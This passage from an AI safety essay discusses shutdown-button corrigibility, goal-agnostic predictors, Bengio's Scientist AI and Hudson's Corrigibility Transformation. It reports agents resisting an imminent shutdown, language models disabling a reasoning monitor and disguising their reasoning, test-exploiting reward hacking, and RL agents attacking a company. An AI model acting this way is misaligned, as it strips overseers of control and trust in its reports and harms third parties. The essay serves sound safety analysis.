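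Raymond D says the argument is likely to fail if the supervisor has to act twice in a row to shut the player down. Suppose the second press follows the first 99% of the time. A player who does nothing after the first press then gets a high score in only 0.5% of games, while one who disconnects the button still gets one in half. Even if only 2% of players disconnect it at that point, they make up 67% of those who then get a high score. So the agent ignores a slight risk of shutdown but resists a shutdown that is about to happen, which is when the people in charge most need it to comply. A comment under *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* makes the same distinction between rare threats, which such an agent mostly ignores, and rare bottlenecks, which it can learn to get past.

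According to another comment, people will ask for results better than any in the records. If a very high score is practically impossible with the button connected, a model that generalises well might disconnect the button when asked for such a score. Raymond D doubts this, because an action that is rare to begin with should stay rare even if the model has learned that it helps, but admits to being confused about how models generalise so far from their data. As with the heater settings, two networks could fit the same records and still differ in whether they disconnect the button.

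Retraining an agent on its own successes would also gradually undo its indifference to the button. If the supervisor presses the button in 1% of games, each round multiplies the odds that the agent disconnects it by 1/0.99, so the probability of disconnecting rises from 2% to 50% in about 390 rounds. If the supervisor pressed it in 10% of games, this would take 37 rounds. Douglas and colleagues used the same procedure to make their tic-tac-toe player stronger, so a developer might well use it without thinking about off switches.

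As Raymond D points out, the argument also depends on the records. A language model that plays an AI system was trained on many stories in which AI systems fight being switched off, so its starting probability may be far above 2%.

### Harmful, careless and misused agents

A character that wants to do harm is as dangerous as an agent trained to want the same thing, and Porby agrees. The pressures that keep a predictor predicting don't make the characters it produces safe, and the *FAQ* says that strongly optimising a character with an arbitrary goal "will probably not end well". It argues that people can get very capable help without such optimisation, since characters of that kind are a tiny part of what a predictor can produce. That makes the harm less likely but no less severe. The argument is also weaker when a difficult request makes an AI system the most probable author, because the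 user may then get such a character without asking for one.

A commenter on the *FAQ* raises a different worry, that a system that cares about nothing may do enormous damage through carelessness. It might be far better than any human at inventing technology but only slightly better at checking what the technology will do. It could then release something irreversible, such as machines that copy themselves uncontrollably, without any part of it wanting that result. A superintelligence with goals would at least try to avoid accidents that ruined its own plans.

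Porby counts this as accidental misuse, because the builders have failed to turn the predictor into an agent that takes no drastic and irreversible step until it is sufficiently sure, usually after consulting people. Porby adds that such an agent would almost certainly not be goal-agnostic. The reply seems right, but it means that the agent's concern for consequences prevents the accident, rather than the predictor's lack of goals. The goal-free model only makes that concern easier to specify.

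porby fully concedes that deliberate misuse remains a risk. The *FAQ* says people should treat the core capabilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons. In the discussion below it, porby put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that to misuse, or about 22 to 24 percentage points, leaving 6 to 8 for everything else. These are one person's guesses, but they show that porby expected goal agnosticism to do much more to prevent accidental takeover than to stop a malicious user.

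Porby and a commenter agreed that releasing such a model for anyone to modify would, in the extreme case, give everyone the means to end the world. The commenter preferred filtered access through a company's servers. Another reader objected that keeping these systems from evil or incompetent people forever would take something like a powerful maximiser, which brings back the problem of giving it the right goal. Porby thinks that a nearly corrigible system would be strong enough, and that people will have one before dangerous optimisers become common.

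### A predictor that never plays a character

Porby would let a predictor play characters and rely on people to choose them carefully. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues would prefer that it play none. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed safety argument for the design's central part, the Predictor.

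An ordinary language model learns what people write. Scientist AI would first turn most of its training text into records of who said what. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company calls its product safe. The data record only that the company said so on a certain date. Whether the product is safe is a separate unknown, which the Predictor has to estimate because the answer helps explain why people said what they said. Suppose companies claim safety for 95% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones. A company's claim then raises the probability that its product is safe only from 50% to 54%.

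Users would ask the Predictor about facts rather than about what somebody would say. In our earlier example of a famous open problem, they would ask how likely the theorem is to be true instead of asking for the rest of a paper. The system would then not need to imitate an author, human or AI.

Its training must also ignore the effects of its predictions. Developers must not reward the Predictor for what happened after somebody used a forecast. They also must not choose between two versions by comparing their errors after people have used their forecasts, which is how our bread shop could have selected for a predictor that steers outcomes. They may still record what happened as ordinary data for a later training run. When a forecast affects its own outcome, the Predictor treats announcing it as an intervention and works out what would follow. If forecasts of 40% and 95% would each be accurate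 once announced, ordinary software chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect.

The same software would provide whatever agency a task needed, with the Predictor as a guardrail. *AI Safety* describes a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose the Predictor estimates that the patch would raise the probability of serious harm from 0.1% to 1%. The log-odds of harm would rise by about 2.3, so if the largest increase allowed is 1, the software would not install the patch.

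Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would be too likely to cause a certain harm even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Suppose we group all the Predictors that training could start from by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

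Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a harmful plan would need the guardrail to underestimate danger on many questions in a consistent way. If a plan depended on 100 separate underestimates, each with a one in ten chance, the probability of all 100 would be 10^−100. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards consequences. But the paper doesn't measure either number for a real network, and the first argument is persuasive only if the errors are largely independent. One hidden planner inside the network could produce all 100 together. Bengio and colleagues reply that the necessary pattern of errors is rare at every level of training loss, whatever produces it, and that the Predictor's written explanations should often expose a planner. They acknowledge that a network might have beliefs that its explanations can't express.

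The bound also doesn't cover misuse, hostile prompts, mistakes caused by too little data, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The paper states what rewriting the training text must achieve but gives no complete method for doing it. *AI Safety* presents Scientist AI as one layer of protection among several, which is appropriate given these limits.

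### A goal that accepts being changed

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2026, ICML) starts with an agent that already has a goal and uses predictions to remove its reason for resisting changes to that goal. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and has to pass a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. If the designer forbids the agent to refuse a request, it goes to the button first, but if the designer rewards it for accepting requests, it tries to trigger them.

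Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests at no cost, which makes the trip to the button a waste of time. The new goal then scores each action by the total that the agent could expect under its old goal if it refused, whether or not it really refuses, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With invented values and a bonus of 1, the scores might be:

| Action | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
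| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

The agent now does best by going straight to the target and accepting any request on the way. The new goal is also myopic, meaning that it covers only the score for the agent's present action. The agent receives that score before the action takes effect, so it gains nothing by protecting its future.

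Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. If an action's effects don't depend on the agent's goal, the new agent does as well as the old one until the first request arrives. No other goal that leads the agent to accept updates can produce better results by the old goal's standards. A further version discourages the agent from creating other agents that would resist correction, but it requires a list of the actions that would create them.

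The proof doesn't rule out every way of blocking a shutdown. An agent might still take an action that happens to prevent shutdown requests if it loses nothing by doing so, and it could do serious damage before anyone sends a request. Hudson gets the predicted totals from a critic, as in the actor-critic systems described earlier, and notes that a critic trained for accuracy might push the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. To prevent this, Hudson proposes making two critics compete, so that neither gains from the choice of action.

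In the first experiment, small networks learned to cross a grid like the one above, with 64 training runs for each method. Shutdown requests came 90% of the time, and agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two relevant layouts. Agents trained in the other ways, including some that received a large reward for accepting, accepted in fewer than 10% of runs. In a second experiment, agents picked fruit and could accept a new policy. A large reward for accepting worked about as well as the transformed goal, but agents trained with that reward often ignored ripe fruit beside them to go after fruit that would trigger an update.

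Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. When the prompt gave passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

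The transformed goal made the models accept shutdown, but they still cheated about 92% of the time. Hudson changed only the prompt, so this experiment tests conditioning as much as the theorem. The models may have worked through the new scoring rule, or they may have inferred that the user wanted them to accept shutdown. Training a language model directly on the transformed reward would be a better test, which Hudson leaves to future work.

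### Whether companies avoid hard optimisation

Another challenge to Porby's case is that the people who pay for AI systems may want stronger agents than a lightly conditioned predictor. The *FAQ* concedes that competition favours those who compete, that a strong optimiser beats a weak one at the same goal, and that small increases in agency help with many tasks.

It replies that a strong optimiser is useful only to somebody who can say exactly what they want. Otherwise the optimiser satisfies the instructions in some strange way, and the customer gets a bad product. Porby expected companies to notice this early, in harmless cases, and to prefer systems that are easier to direct. In 2023 porby gave about a 70% probability that roughly goal-agnostic designs could provide strongly superhuman abilities in a useful way and that the industry would naturally move towards them.

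By 2026 the industry had moved further towards reward training than this suggests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been trained with reinforcement learning. Their base was still a predictor, and nobody has built anything like the unlimited chess search. So porby may have been right that companies would keep building on predictors, but it now looks wrong to expect them to stay close to goal agnosticism.

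In 2023, porby thought looser forms of predictive training were the main way the industry might abandon goal agnosticism, but also saw a risk in reward training. The *FAQ* says that rewarding an already capable model for distant results might add enough ability to tempt developers to take it too far. Porby suspected, though, that such training would make models useless before it made them dangerous. The July attack is evidence against this, because the agents were skilled enough to break into a real company while pursuing a score in a way that OpenAI hadn't intended.

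Bad behaviour may not put buyers off. Suppose a mildly conditioned system completes 50 jobs in 100. An agent trained hard on results completes 80, visibly cheats on two, and harms a stranger on one more. Many companies would buy the second system despite the two visible failures, and the harm to the stranger costs them nothing unless somebody holds them liable. Porby's argument works for failures that are frequent, easy to notice and expensive for the buyer. Scientist AI would have to compete in the same market without training its Predictor on the results of its own actions, which its rules forbid.
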